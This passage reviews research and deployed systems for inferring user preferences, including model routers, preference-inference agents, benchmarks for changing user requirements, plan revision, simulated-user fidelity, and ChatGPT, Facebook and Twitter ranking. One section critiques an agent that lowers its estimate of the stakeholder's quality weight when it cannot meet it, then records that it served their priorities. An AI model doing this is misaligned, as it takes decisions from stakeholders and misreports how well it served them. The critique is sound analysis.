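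Six questions is a plausible number for simulated users, who always pick the answer with the higher score. Four well-chosen questions could separate ten levels, since four two-way choices distinguish 16 cases. Real users would need more questions because they make mistakes and may not be able to tell which of two answers to a hard mathematics problem is right. In the simulation, another language model supplied the quality scores.

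The router also had a higher hypervolume than every competitor on the three datasets that matched its training, though this result is less relevant to learning preferences.

| Dataset | New router | Best rival | Ideal router |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.844 | 0.776 | 0.924 |
| Mathematics | 0.672 | 0.627 | 0.870 |
| Programming | 0.754 | 0.718 | 0.851 |

On three unfamiliar datasets, the router narrowly beat all rivals on two and lost to one of them on the third, by 0.567 to 0.626. The experimenters set the rivals' trade-off directly, so the rivals did not have to infer it, and their lower scores reflect weaker routing rather than a worse estimate of the user's preferences. A more direct test would measure each simulated user's regret when the router misjudged w.

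Zeng and colleagues also tested the router on users whose score multiplies powers of quality and price instead of adding the two, and it kept its lead. The logarithm of such a score is again a weighted sum, so this departs less from additivity than it seems to.

The choices in this design come from the person whose weights the router needs, and they involve real answers and prices. But the design assumes that those weights stay fixed while the router collects the choices. Because averaging ignores the order of the choices, the router would blend six choices a user made on a tight budget with six made after the budget grew.

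### Comparisons when the scores are unknown too

The router has a quality score and a price for every answer and lacks only the weight. The agent of Mu and colleagues instead receives the weights with each comparison and has to learn the scores. An agent with neither could not work out both by watching choices, because halving every quality score and doubling the weight on quality leaves each total, and so each choice, the same.

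Such learning can take a lot of feedback. In each round of the tests by Mu and colleagues, a program compared 300 pairs of behaviours under each of 10 sets of weights, giving 3,000 answers. In a simulated highway-driving task, the resulting agent did better than one trained directly on the true reward. The program had derived every answer from that same reward, so the answers contained no further information about what people want from a driver, and the advantage must have come from the way the agent learned.

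Drago and colleagues supply neither scores nor weights. In their model, the scale of each objective reflects its importance. They prove that even unlimited comparisons leave some questions open:

- With two objectives, the comparisons determine both, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict.
- With three or more objectives that conflict, infinitely many different sets of objectives fit the same answers.
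- The overall total is determined in every case.

An agent could therefore learn which reports a stakeholder likes best overall without learning how much low cost, speed and quality each contribute to that preference. This is enough to pick the next report, but not to predict what the stakeholder would want if speed became twice as important. A manager agent usually has an advantage because it already has separate measures of cost and time.

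### Inferring weights from the agent's own results

Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters Now*, address weights that are both hidden and changing. They treat the weights as a hidden state that drifts with circumstances. Their method, Dynamic Preference Inference, repeats three steps as the agent works:

1. A neural network reads the last few states of the environment and produces a belief about the current weights, with a best guess and a degree of uncertainty.
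2. The program draws eight sets of weights from this belief and estimates how much weighted reward the agent can expect under each.
3. The agent acts on the set with the highest expected reward.

To update a belief by Bayes' rule, the agent needs a likelihood, which measures how well each possible set of weights explains the evidence. Cao and colleagues use:

likelihood ∝ exp(β × (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ))

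Here G₁ is the agent's own estimate of its future reward on the first objective, and so on. The network that produces the beliefs therefore learns to maximise:

β × expected weighted reward − distance from the prior

The prior is a starting belief centred on equal weights, and it keeps the agent from moving to extremes without strong evidence. The training objective also includes the usual terms for learning a policy and estimating rewards, plus two smaller terms. One keeps the network's best estimate of the weights close to the weights the agent acts on. The other pushes the weights to point in the same direction as the expected rewards, which discourages the agent from giving weight to objectives it cannot currently achieve.

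The researchers tested the method in three simulated settings. In the first, an agent waits in a queue for food and can cut in line, which saves time but is unfair to others. In the second, it crosses a maze with hazards, a deadline and limited energy. In the third, it controls a running robot. Sudden events make each task harder. In the maze, for example, the remaining time may shrink by 30 per cent, new hazards may appear, or each step may start to use twice as much energy.

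| Agent | Success in queue | Success in maze | Success with robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 10% | 1% | not tested |
| Weights set by a rule for each event | 25% | 0% | 53% |
| Dynamic Preference Inference | 40% | 59% | 81% |
| Reward for success only | 47% | 61% | not tested |
| Detailed rules and direct information about events | 49% | 63% | 100% |

In the queue experiment, Cao and colleagues also measured average reward over the first eight steps after an event. Their agent recovered faster than the agents with fixed, random or simple rule-based weights. They plot this gain as curves but don't give numbers for it.

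The fourth row of the table weakens the case for inferring weights. An ordinary agent with no changing weights, rewarded only for succeeding, succeeded slightly more often than Cao and colleagues' agent in both settings where they tried it. It did much worse on total reward, and Cao and colleagues argue that their agent's strength is doing reasonably well on both measures. But they used the same weights to calculate total reward before and after every event, so the events changed the situation without changing what anyone wanted. Even a stakeholder whose weights never change would want the agent to take a shorter route when the deadline moves earlier.

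### Whose priorities does the agent infer?

A more basic objection is that the agent never receives evidence from a stakeholder. It uses its own expected reward as the likelihood, so it treats weights as more probable if it can already score well under them.

Suppose the agent in the running example has been using the low-quality plan A and at first considers quality weights of 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely. Plan A is worth 0.69 under the first weight and 0.41 under the second. With β = 1, the value used in the experiments, the probability that the weight is 0.3 rises to exp(0.69) / (exp(0.69) + exp(0.41)), or about 0.57. If the agent had been using plan C, the same calculation would have raised the probability that the weight is 0.7 to about 0.58. The stakeholder has said and done nothing in either case, so the agent using plan A concludes that quality probably matters less only because it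 has been producing poor reports.

The formula resembles the Boltzmann rule for inferring weights from a person's choices, but that rule compares the option someone chose with the options they passed over, and here nobody has chosen anything. Picking the best of eight sets of weights adds to the bias because it favours whichever priorities are easiest to satisfy. An agent that maximises current satisfaction has a similar incentive to change the stakeholder's preferences, whereas this agent changes its estimate of them.

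Penalties create a further problem. Hazards in the maze can only lower the score, so when the agent expects more of them, the likelihood is higher for weights that give hazards less importance. A person would probably want the agent to be more careful instead. In an episode that Cao and colleagues illustrate, the agent avoided hazards more after new ones appeared, so other parts of the training may offset this effect.

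As further evidence that the inferred weights make sense, Cao and colleagues report that after an event, the weights line up more closely with the rewards the agent is receiving. However, one term in the training objective directly encourages the weights to line up with expected rewards, so training should produce much of this effect whether or not the weights are right. The experiments contain no true weights to compare the inferred ones with.

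The researchers draw on psychological work on self-regulation, the way people adjust their own goals as circumstances change, and do not present their agent as someone's delegate. In their main example, a hungry person who is running out of time starts to care less about fairness and cuts in line. Someone who gives up an unattainable goal for an attainable one may be acting sensibly. If the priorities are the agent's own, there is no stakeholder whose wishes it could misread, so the objection is much weaker.

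That answer does not apply to delegated work. When a manager agent finds that it cannot deliver good quality by the deadline, the stakeholder may want to extend the deadline, pay for more help or cancel the report. An agent that responds by lowering its estimate of the quality weight takes that decision away from them, and it will record that it served their priorities well.

A designer could keep most of the method but change the evidence it uses. The network could still track a drifting belief about the weights, and the policy could still respond to it, but the likelihood would be the probability of the stakeholder's latest choice or answer under each set of weights. Circumstances such as an approaching deadline could then also count as evidence, if someone had first observed how they change this stakeholder's choices.

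## Experiments in which the user's wishes appear or change during the task

A manager agent that questions the stakeholder only once, before work starts, will miss anything the stakeholder realises or reconsiders later. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test whether agents can adapt when this happens. In each, a simulated user follows a script, so the experimenters know what the user wants at every moment. Only one script changes the user's weights; the others reveal or change single requirements, such as a flavour, a price limit or a destination.

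### A stakeholder who re-ranks cost, speed and quality

Manager Agent Gym, a simulator by Masters and colleagues, has 20 workflows, including launching an airline route, applying for a banking licence, recalling a product and negotiating a contract. Workers join and leave during the task, and the weights differ by kind of workflow. In legal work, most of the weight is on governance and compliance, whereas in technology projects 25 per cent is on quality and 15 to 20 per cent on speed. Where preferences change, the stakeholder usually emphasises speed first, quality from about a third of the way through, and compliance from about two-thirds.

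Masters and colleagues tested three managers built on GPT-5 and ran each workflow five times. One manager reasoned step by step about its next action. Another assigned every task to a worker at the start. The third had to take a randomly selected type of action. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Manager | Goals reached | Constraints respected |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons step by step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
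| Assigns everything at once | 0.502 | 0.475 |
| Acts at random | 0.135 | 0.432 |

The step-by-step manager took 46.9 simulated hours on average, largely because tasks sat waiting for human workers to finish earlier ones. Assigning everything at once was much faster in 16 of the 20 workflows. (The random manager took 2.7 hours, but it completed none of the tasks it generated.)

The manager that planned everything in advance reached the most goals, even though it could not respond to a later change of priorities. This is weaker evidence against adapting than it seems, because the goal score gives each deliverable a fixed number of points regardless of the current weights, so following a change in weights does not raise a manager's score. Preference alignment, the weighted score, does depend on the weights, but its published definition does not specify which weights apply after a change. Suppose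 a finished project scores 0.9 for speed, 0.5 for quality and 0.2 for compliance. It earns 0.68 with early weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and 0.40 with late weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

A more basic gap is that Masters and colleagues report no runs of the same workflows with fixed weights. Their results therefore cannot separate the effect of changing the weights from the ordinary difficulty of running a large project.

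The step-by-step test was repeated with an older model, GPT-4.1. GPT-5 reached more goals than GPT-4.1 and split tasks into smaller ones 14 times as often, but it matched the stakeholder's preferences no better. It also sent fewer than half as many messages to workers and the stakeholder (213 against 509).

### Wishes the user has not yet expressed

Some wishes come to light during a task because nobody mentioned them earlier, and others because the user had not thought of them. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on shopping and travel booking with four kinds of preference. In one scenario, a user wants a protein powder:

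- **Unstated:** the powder must be gluten-free, but the user mentions this only if the agent asks.
- **Flexible:** the user would like a powder without genetically modified ingredients, and a product that fails on this still earns 4 points out of 10 for it.
- **Unachievable:** the user wants strawberry, which is unavailable, and will settle for vanilla once the agent explains the problem.
- **Triggered:** the user wants the 19-serving pack, but realises this only when the agent mentions that size. A general question about size will not bring it out.

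Each domain has 100 scenarios, with an average of about 5 preferences in shopping and 11 in travel. The table gives the range of average scores across five language models with an ordinary prompt, counting only completed tasks.

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated | 0.71–0.80 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.87–0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Unachievable | 0.61–0.82 | 0.42–0.61 |
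| Triggered | 0.09–0.23 | 0.38–0.66 |

The scoring rule partly explains the high scores for flexible preferences. An agent that satisfies 80 per cent of them and gets half credit for the rest scores 0.9, even if it never notices that the user was flexible. The scores for unstated preferences are also weak evidence that an agent asks good questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 sent the user no messages in at least half of its completed shopping tasks, and it still scored 0.71. Many products presumably have the features that people want, so an agent can often satisfy an unstated preference by luck.

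Triggered preferences were clearly the hardest in shopping. In travel they were about as hard as unachievable ones, although the researchers describe them as hardest in both domains. The number of options may explain the difference. A travel agent chooses among about 14 candidates for each booking, so it has a fair chance of mentioning the feature that matters, whereas the shop has 1.2 million products. Some failures also came from the simulated user, which revealed the preference only 78 per cent of the time in shopping and 75 per cent in travel when an agent mentioned the right feature.

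Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best results, satisfying every preference in 29.1 per cent of shopping scenarios and 21 per cent of travel scenarios. One prompt made the agent state at each step whether it was unsure what the user wanted, and ask if it was. With this prompt, Claude's success rate rose from 25.7 to 29.1 per cent in shopping but fell from 21 to 19 per cent in travel. DeepSeek asked so many questions in travel that it finished only 57 per cent of the tasks, down from 100 per cent.

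The number of runs behind these figures is unclear. The description of the experiment gives one run per scenario, while the caption of the results table gives three. Most of the rates are whole percentages, as one run of each of 100 scenarios would produce, but some, such as 25.7, match a count out of 300. Even with 300 runs for each prompt, Claude's gain of 3.4 points in shopping would be about the size of its standard error.

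Agents may also forget a preference after hearing it. In *AdaPlanBench*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to plan household tasks such as getting wrinkles out of a suit. A simulated user disclosed each constraint only after a plan had broken it. Some constraints were facts, such as having no iron at home, and others were preferences, such as a worry about tools that produce high heat. The best model, GPT-5, found an acceptable plan for 67.75 per cent of the 307 tasks. After disclosure, the models broke preferences an average of 0.50 times per task and facts 0.30 times. This difference may not mean that the models respect preferences less, because their plans also ran into nearly three times as many preferences as facts per turn, which gave them more preferences to forget.

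### Wishes the user has withdrawn

In *ACCORD* and *AdaPlanBench*, the agent mainly has to collect requirements. When a user changes their mind, the agent must also drop some. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called IntentFlux. It turns tasks that a program can grade, such as maths problems, code and database queries, into conversations in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. The benchmark includes a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade.

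With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the agent, the mean score on 627 tasks fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the average number of outdated requirements per conversation rose from about 1.6 to 4.7. The score fell from 0.582 to 0.273 on one set of programming problems but rose slightly on a test of function calls.

The harder conversations were also longer, with 37 turns instead of 13. To check whether length made them harder, Zhang and colleagues gave another model, Qwen3.5-122B, all the requirements in the first message, then sent messages confirming that nothing had changed. The model scored 0.734, close to the 0.778 it scored when the whole task came in a single message. In conversations of the same length with real changes, it scored 0.469.

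Length therefore explains little of the overall loss, though it explains all of it on the maths problems, where the padded and changing conversations both scored 0.667. But unlike the changing conversations, the padded ones contain no outdated requirements and state all the current ones together. The remaining gap could therefore come partly from having to gather requirements scattered over many messages. Zhang and colleagues' reading of the transcripts gives this explanation some support. Agents often left out what the user had withdrawn, and in function calls a common mistake was to put a new value in the wrong place.

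*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) separates several of these effects by using a simulated user that can reveal details gradually, replace one detail with another, or switch to a related task. The table shows how often GPT 5.5 got the final answer right when each kind of change happened twice.

| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Programming |
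|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Details revealed gradually | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Details revised | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All three kinds of change | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Revisions alone did little harm, and the apparent gain in programming amounts to only two of 50 problems. If a stakeholder replaces a $5,000 budget with a $7,000 one, a model like GPT 5.5 will usually use the new figure. Switching tasks did the most harm in maths and database queries, and gradual disclosure did the most harm in web search.

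This makes it doubtful that outdated requirements alone explain the losses in IntentFlux. Even at its easiest level, where a typical conversation has only one or two outdated requirements, GPT-5.4's share of fully correct answers fell from 61 to 38 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because Tack and colleagues never have the user withdraw a requirement without replacing it, and such withdrawals may be harder to follow.

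### Keeping a record of what the user wants now

Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a second model updates a list of current requirements after each message. It deletes whatever the user has withdrawn and any conclusions that depended on it. The agent then receives the list alongside the latest message. The table compares this remedy with two common ways of shortening a long conversation, again using Qwen3.5-122B.

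| What the agent worked from | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Conversation with a rolling summary | 0.354 |
| Conversation only | 0.367 |
| Conversation with older parts compacted | 0.392 |
| Conversation plus the model's list of requirements | 0.467 |
| Conversation plus the correct list | 0.549 |
| Final task in a single message | 0.778 |

A summary can preserve both an old requirement and its replacement, leaving the agent to work out which one applies. The list recovered about a quarter of the gap between the full conversation and the single message. Even a perfect list of the current requirements would have recovered only 44 per cent. Tack and colleagues found a similar partial recovery with GPT 5.5 on database queries. Restating the correct current request at every turn raised accuracy after task switches from 65 to 75 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a single message.

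The list itself may not be what helped. In a separate comparison that equalised the number of model calls and the amount of text, a plain recap of the conversation scored 0.441 and the full system 0.428, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The practical lesson for a manager agent may simply be to restate its understanding of the priorities regularly, which would also give the stakeholder a chance to correct it.

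The stakeholder can also restate the request. In a version of the test with live tools, the agent's partial-credit score was 0.697 when nothing changed and 0.594 when requirements changed during the task. When the simulated user repeated the final request in full at the end, the score was 0.720. The agent completed 19 per cent of tasks perfectly in all three cases, so the recap helped it do more of each task but not complete more tasks perfectly.

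### Changing course after work has begun

An agent that has understood a new request may already have acted on the old one. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, argue that how well it can adapt depends on which of its steps it can undo. They sort steps into four classes:

- **Idempotent** steps, such as reading a file, change nothing in the outside world.
- **Reversible** steps, such as creating a file, have an exact undo.
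- **Compensable** steps have no exact undo, but the agent can make amends, for example by cancelling a booking for a fee or correcting an email.
- **Irreversible** steps, such as a settled payment, allow no acceptable remedy.

When a revision arrives, the method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible step that conflicts with it. It returns to just before that step, undoes or compensates for that step and later ones where it can, and plans again from there. Suppose a manager agent following the cheap plan A has read the sources, drafted an outline, booked an inexpensive writer and formatted the first pages. The stakeholder then decides that quality matters most. The agent keeps the reading and the outline, cancels the writer, deletes the pages and makes a new plan. A full restart would mean reading the sources and drafting the outline again.

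Zhai and colleagues prove that returning to this point has the lowest cost, provided that going back further never costs less and that only compensable and irreversible steps can conflict with the new request. The second assumption is doubtful when the user's priorities change. If the user first wants a cheap report and then a good one, the original outline may be wrong, but the method would keep it because it is easy to delete. The method can also discard useful work done after the conflict, because it only considers returning to a single earlier point.

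The experiments tested the method with DeepSeek-V3 on planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report, each taking 12 to 15 steps. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the revision | Quality | Steps discarded | Undoing actions | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew about it from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Restarted from scratch | 3.17 | 11.41 | 3.44 | 116,600 |
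| Revised the plan | 3.07 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Continued without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignored it | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 110,000 |

Revising the plan nearly matched restarting in quality because most of the work that a restart discarded was still valid and had to be redone. Across all runs with real language models, revising scored 0.11 lower on average than restarting, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.27 lower to 0.05 higher, so a small loss in quality remains possible. Revising also used 17 per cent more tokens. Its advantage is that it avoids cancelled bookings, correction emails and repeated work.

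The test also suited the method, because each revision contradicted the first compensable step the agent had taken and little else needed to change. If a stakeholder moved from wanting a cheap report to wanting a good one, the change could affect nearly every step, and revising would differ little from starting again. The experiment included changes of priority, but these altered the order of the tasks, not the weights on objectives. For these changes, revising scored 3.11, restarting 3.22, and continuing under the new instruction 2.93.

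No method of revising can recover a settled payment, so Zhai and colleagues suggest leaving irreversible steps until later where possible. Waiting is worth at most the chance of a change times the regret that change would cause, as in the earlier calculation about a contract that the agent can cancel.

### How far simulated users resemble people

All these results depend on simulated users, which in several of the experiments are language models. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared such users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The people and the models brought the same customer-service requests to the same agent, GPT-4o. The agent's success rate varied from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent depending on which model played the customer.

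For the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of success with simulated customers, from 0 to 100 per cent. The simulated average was therefore 50 per cent. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, but the two averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and with 39.0 per cent on tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time. Some of the first discrepancy is probably due to chance, because the researchers put a task in the 0 per cent group after only five failures.

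The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded with 39.4 per cent of the first group's requests and 50.6 per cent of the second's.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 31 simulators, 451 people and 165 tasks. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour and ratings resembled people's. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Simulated users were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and rarely objected to the agent's mistakes. More capable models were not reliably better at playing users. GPT-5.1, which plays the user in *ACCORD*, scored 73.5.

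These faults can make benchmark results too high or too low. A simulated user who volunteers everything makes an agent's job easier, and Zhou and colleagues found that simulation generally inflated success. But the user in *ACCORD* is instructed to hold preferences back, which may make the task harder than it would be with a real shopper, who might mention a gluten allergy unprompted. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 messages from their simulated user and found that 96 per cent carried out the scripted change correctly, but this does not show that people change their minds in this way.

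Even the human participants were playing assigned roles and did not actually need protein powder or a flight. The studies could therefore compare how people and models express wishes they are given, but could not show how people's own wishes form or change. A benchmark could better capture this by letting people delegate work they need done and recording what they ask for at each stage.

Language models also graded much of the work. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents adapt to how a user likes to interact, reports correlations of 0.52 to 0.78 between its model judges and human ratings. Judges of that quality can rank agents roughly, but they probably can't reliably detect a difference of a tenth of a point, like the one between revising and restarting. The maths, code and travel results are more reliable in this respect because ordinary programs checked the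 answers.

### Whether newer models do better

None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026, and several of the tested models are now old. Masters and colleagues used GPT-5, *ACCORD* tested no models newer than GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the main streaming experiment used DeepSeek-V3, from 2024. Zhang and colleagues included newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and Tack and colleagues included GPT-5.5.

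Among the OpenAI models that Tack and colleagues tested, accuracy on programming problems with all three kinds of change rose from 0 per cent for GPT 5.1 to 62 for GPT 5.2 and 80 for GPT 5.5. GPT 5.1 scored 0 because it tended to use up the 100 tool calls it was allowed per turn, mostly on searching through files. On maths, however, the changes lowered the three models' accuracy by 16, 16 and 18.5 percentage points. The low absolute scores in these benchmarks will probably soon be out of date, but over those three versions the models got no better at following a changing request on problems they could already solve.

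## Deployed systems: model routing in ChatGPT and feed ranking at Facebook and Twitter

A script specifies what a simulated user wants, but nobody has written down the priorities of the real people who use ChatGPT, Facebook and Twitter. The companies that run these systems have had to set the trade-offs anyway. Most of the public evidence about the results comes from company announcements, leaked documents and press reports, and lacks a control group. An independent audit of Twitter is better evidence because it compared two feeds for the same people.

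### ChatGPT's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, ChatGPT began to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before answering. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router based this choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data about when users switched models, how often they preferred a response and whether answers were correct.

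These signals covered some users and some preferences better than others. At launch only paying users had a menu for switching models, so the switching signal must have come mainly from them. Correctness is easy to measure for a sum but not for advice about a difficult colleague. OpenAI's announcement gave no formula or weights, unlike the research routers with published rewards, so outsiders could not tell how much quality the router would give up for a faster or cheaper answer.

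Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of worse performance from GPT-5 and that many people blamed its router. Users had often assumed that GPT-5 was one model, but it was a set of models, some weaker and cheaper, others stronger and more expensive. The Decoder reported that some users found the routing opaque and unreliable, and some suspected OpenAI of using it to send costly requests to cheaper models.

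Others mainly wanted the return of GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had removed when it launched GPT-5. The programmer Simon Willison quoted one user who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration and "emotional nuance". No change to the router's weights could have satisfied that user, because the router could choose only among GPT-5 models.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within five days, and three days after that gave GPT-5 a warmer default personality. It kept automatic routing for longer but gradually withdrew it. The main changes are listed in OpenAI's product update log, *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄*.

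| Date | Change | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Launch of GPT-5 with automatic routing; removal of GPT-4o | All signed-in users |
| 12 August 2025 | Choice of Auto, Fast or Thinking; return of GPT-4o | Paying users |
| 11 December 2025 | End of automatic switching to reasoning | Free plan and Go, a cheap subscription |
| 13 February 2026 | Final removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Paying users |
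| 10 June 2026 | New menu of thinking levels, with automatic switching as an option | Plus and Pro subscribers |
| 14 September 2026 | End of automatic switching, except for safety | Plus and Pro subscribers |

The safety exception began as a test in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system could switch models for individual messages in a sensitive or emotional conversation. For those messages, OpenAI's judgement about suitable care could override the user's choice of model.

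By late 2026 most people set the trade-off between speed and depth themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that Plus and Pro subscribers use a slider that runs from Instant to higher thinking levels. Free and Go users get a small, fast model and can press a Think button for harder questions. Business customers still have a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking automatically. ChatGPT may also switch models when someone reaches a usage limit, so OpenAI's limited computing capacity still affects which model answers.

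### Whose costs did the router save?

Users with a free account or a flat subscription pay no more for a slow, carefully reasoned answer than for a quick one, though they wait longer and may use more of their allowance. OpenAI pays for the extra computing. Sending an easy question to the fast model therefore suits both. On a hard question their interests can conflict, because the user may want the better answer and OpenAI saves money by giving the quick one.

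The available figures do not suggest that the router reduced the use of expensive models overall. After it arrived, use of reasoning models rose from under 1 to 7 per cent among free users, according to AI News' *OpenAI Rolls Back ChatGPT’s Model Router System for Most Users* (2025), a repost of a WIRED report. Among Plus subscribers it rose from 7 to 24 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The router could still have sent some requests to a weaker model than they needed. The launch also changed the models and the menu, so the router may not explain the whole increase.

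OpenAI said that it ended automatic reasoning for Free and Go users "to maximize choice". An unnamed source in the report that AI News reposted said the reason was that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. Both explanations could be true. If the source was right, these users lost a router trained on users' preferences and on correct answers because it lowered a different measure, daily use, that matters to OpenAI's business.

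The change also made the fastest and cheapest version of GPT-5.2 the default for hundreds of millions of people, which probably saved OpenAI money, whatever its reasons were. Free users who never opened the tools menu would no longer get a reasoned answer to a hard question. Very few free users had chosen reasoning before the router existed, but that may be because most people keep the default setting rather than because they prefer quick answers.

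### Facebook's points for interactions

Facebook published no weights either, but leaked documents revealed them. In January 2018, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, reported the points that the company used to measure success:

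| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

A comment earned as many points as 30 likes, whether it was grateful or furious. In 2018, a BuzzFeed list about things white people say received 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race. If all of those comments counted as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before the multipliers.

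Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. The documents showed that the company also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had been falling through 2017 and it feared that people might eventually leave. The points could serve both aims only if the interactions that kept people active were also good for them.

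The change worked in some respects. Time spent on Facebook fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and company tests in August 2018 mostly showed an improvement in the number of daily users. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Hagey and Horwitz give no sample sizes for the tests or the surveys, so readers can't tell how large either effect was.

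The weights also changed what people posted. Facebook's researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party has reason to blame an algorithm for its own negativity. Still, they describe a problem that experiments with a fixed set of options cannot reveal. Once publishers and parties learned what the feed rewarded, they produced more of it, so the feed was ranking a worse set of posts with the same weights.

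### The weight on anger

Facebook introduced the reactions "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" in 2016. From 2017, its ranking algorithm gave each of them five times the weight of a like, according to the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). One employee warned that this could produce more controversial than agreeable content and lead to spam and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Facebook's data scientists later confirmed part of this concern when they found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content (Shorenstein Center, *Social media is designed to create strong emotions*).

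By October 2021, Facebook had cut the weight on "angry" to zero. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mentioned the cut in a reply to the Post and defended the original weights. It argued that a less common reaction shows stronger interest than a routine like, and pointed out that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so with equal weights "love" had far more influence on the feed as a whole.

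That is a good answer to the charge that Facebook designed the whole feed around anger, but it doesn't settle what happened to divisive posts. A post with 300 angry reactions earned 1,500 points from them, as much as from 1,500 likes, regardless of how many loves other posts received. An angry reaction is also ambiguous, because the reader may be angry at the post, or may be glad to have read it and angry about the injustice it describes. Setting the weight to zero stops anger at a post from promoting it, but also discards the angry reactions of readers who were glad to have read it.

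Facebook's data scientists also wanted to remove a boost for posts that the algorithm expected people to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. The company did this for civic and health information in the spring of 2020, after early tests showed that it reduced false content. Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change, but an internal memo reported his condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." (MSI stands for meaningful social interactions.)

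Under this condition, a correction to the score had to pass a test based on that same score. If a feed already earns the most points it can, any change to the ranking will lower its points or leave them the same. A rule against a material loss of points therefore blocks the largest corrections, including those that would remove posts people dislike but cannot resist answering.

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. This is reasonable, but the data scientists had made a narrower claim, that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people would exploit any optimisation and that a team worked to limit the damage. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less emphasis to predicted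 comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said that for such topics the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

### What Twitter's users did and what they said they wanted

Facebook's formula treats a comment as a sign that someone values a post. To test that assumption, researchers need to ask the same people what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to respond in any of ten ways, such as replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes.

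They recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

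The table shows how far the algorithm's choices differed from the chronological feed. The unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings varied within the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
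| Reader's opinion of their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

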